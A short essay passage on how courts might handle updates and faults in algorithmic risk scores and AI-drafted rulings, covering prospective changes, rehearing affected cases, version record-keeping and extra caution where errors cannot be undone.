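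Leaving a known fault in place would be worse than treating earlier and later cases differently, because the fault would affect everyone who came later. Courts already face this problem when a legislature changes the sentence for an offence or a higher court reinterprets a statute. They announce the change, set a starting date and apply it to everyone from then on. A court should treat a new threshold or model version the same way. It can also hold ordinary updates for a fixed date each quarter and make only urgent corrections in between.

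Deciding what to do about past cases is harder. If the court moved a threshold because its policy changed, earlier decisions were right under the old policy, but if it fixed a fault, some people were treated wrongly under the court's own rules. Suppose a software error added a point to the scores of 600 defendants, and 15 of them are still in jail awaiting trial. The court should rehear those 15 cases within days, then tell the lawyers for the other defendants whose cases are open. It should also tell people whose cases have closed, because someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail may have grounds to reopen the case. The court can do this only if it kept a record of the system version and score for every case.

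If an assistant's output were faulty, the court would have to find every ruling that relied on it, including rulings where the judge edited the draft and rulings that later orders have cited. A final order also stands until someone challenges it, and a tenant who has already lost her home gains little from a correction to the ruling. Courts should therefore be slower to allow AI drafts in cases where a mistake can't be undone, even if the error rate is the same as in other cases.
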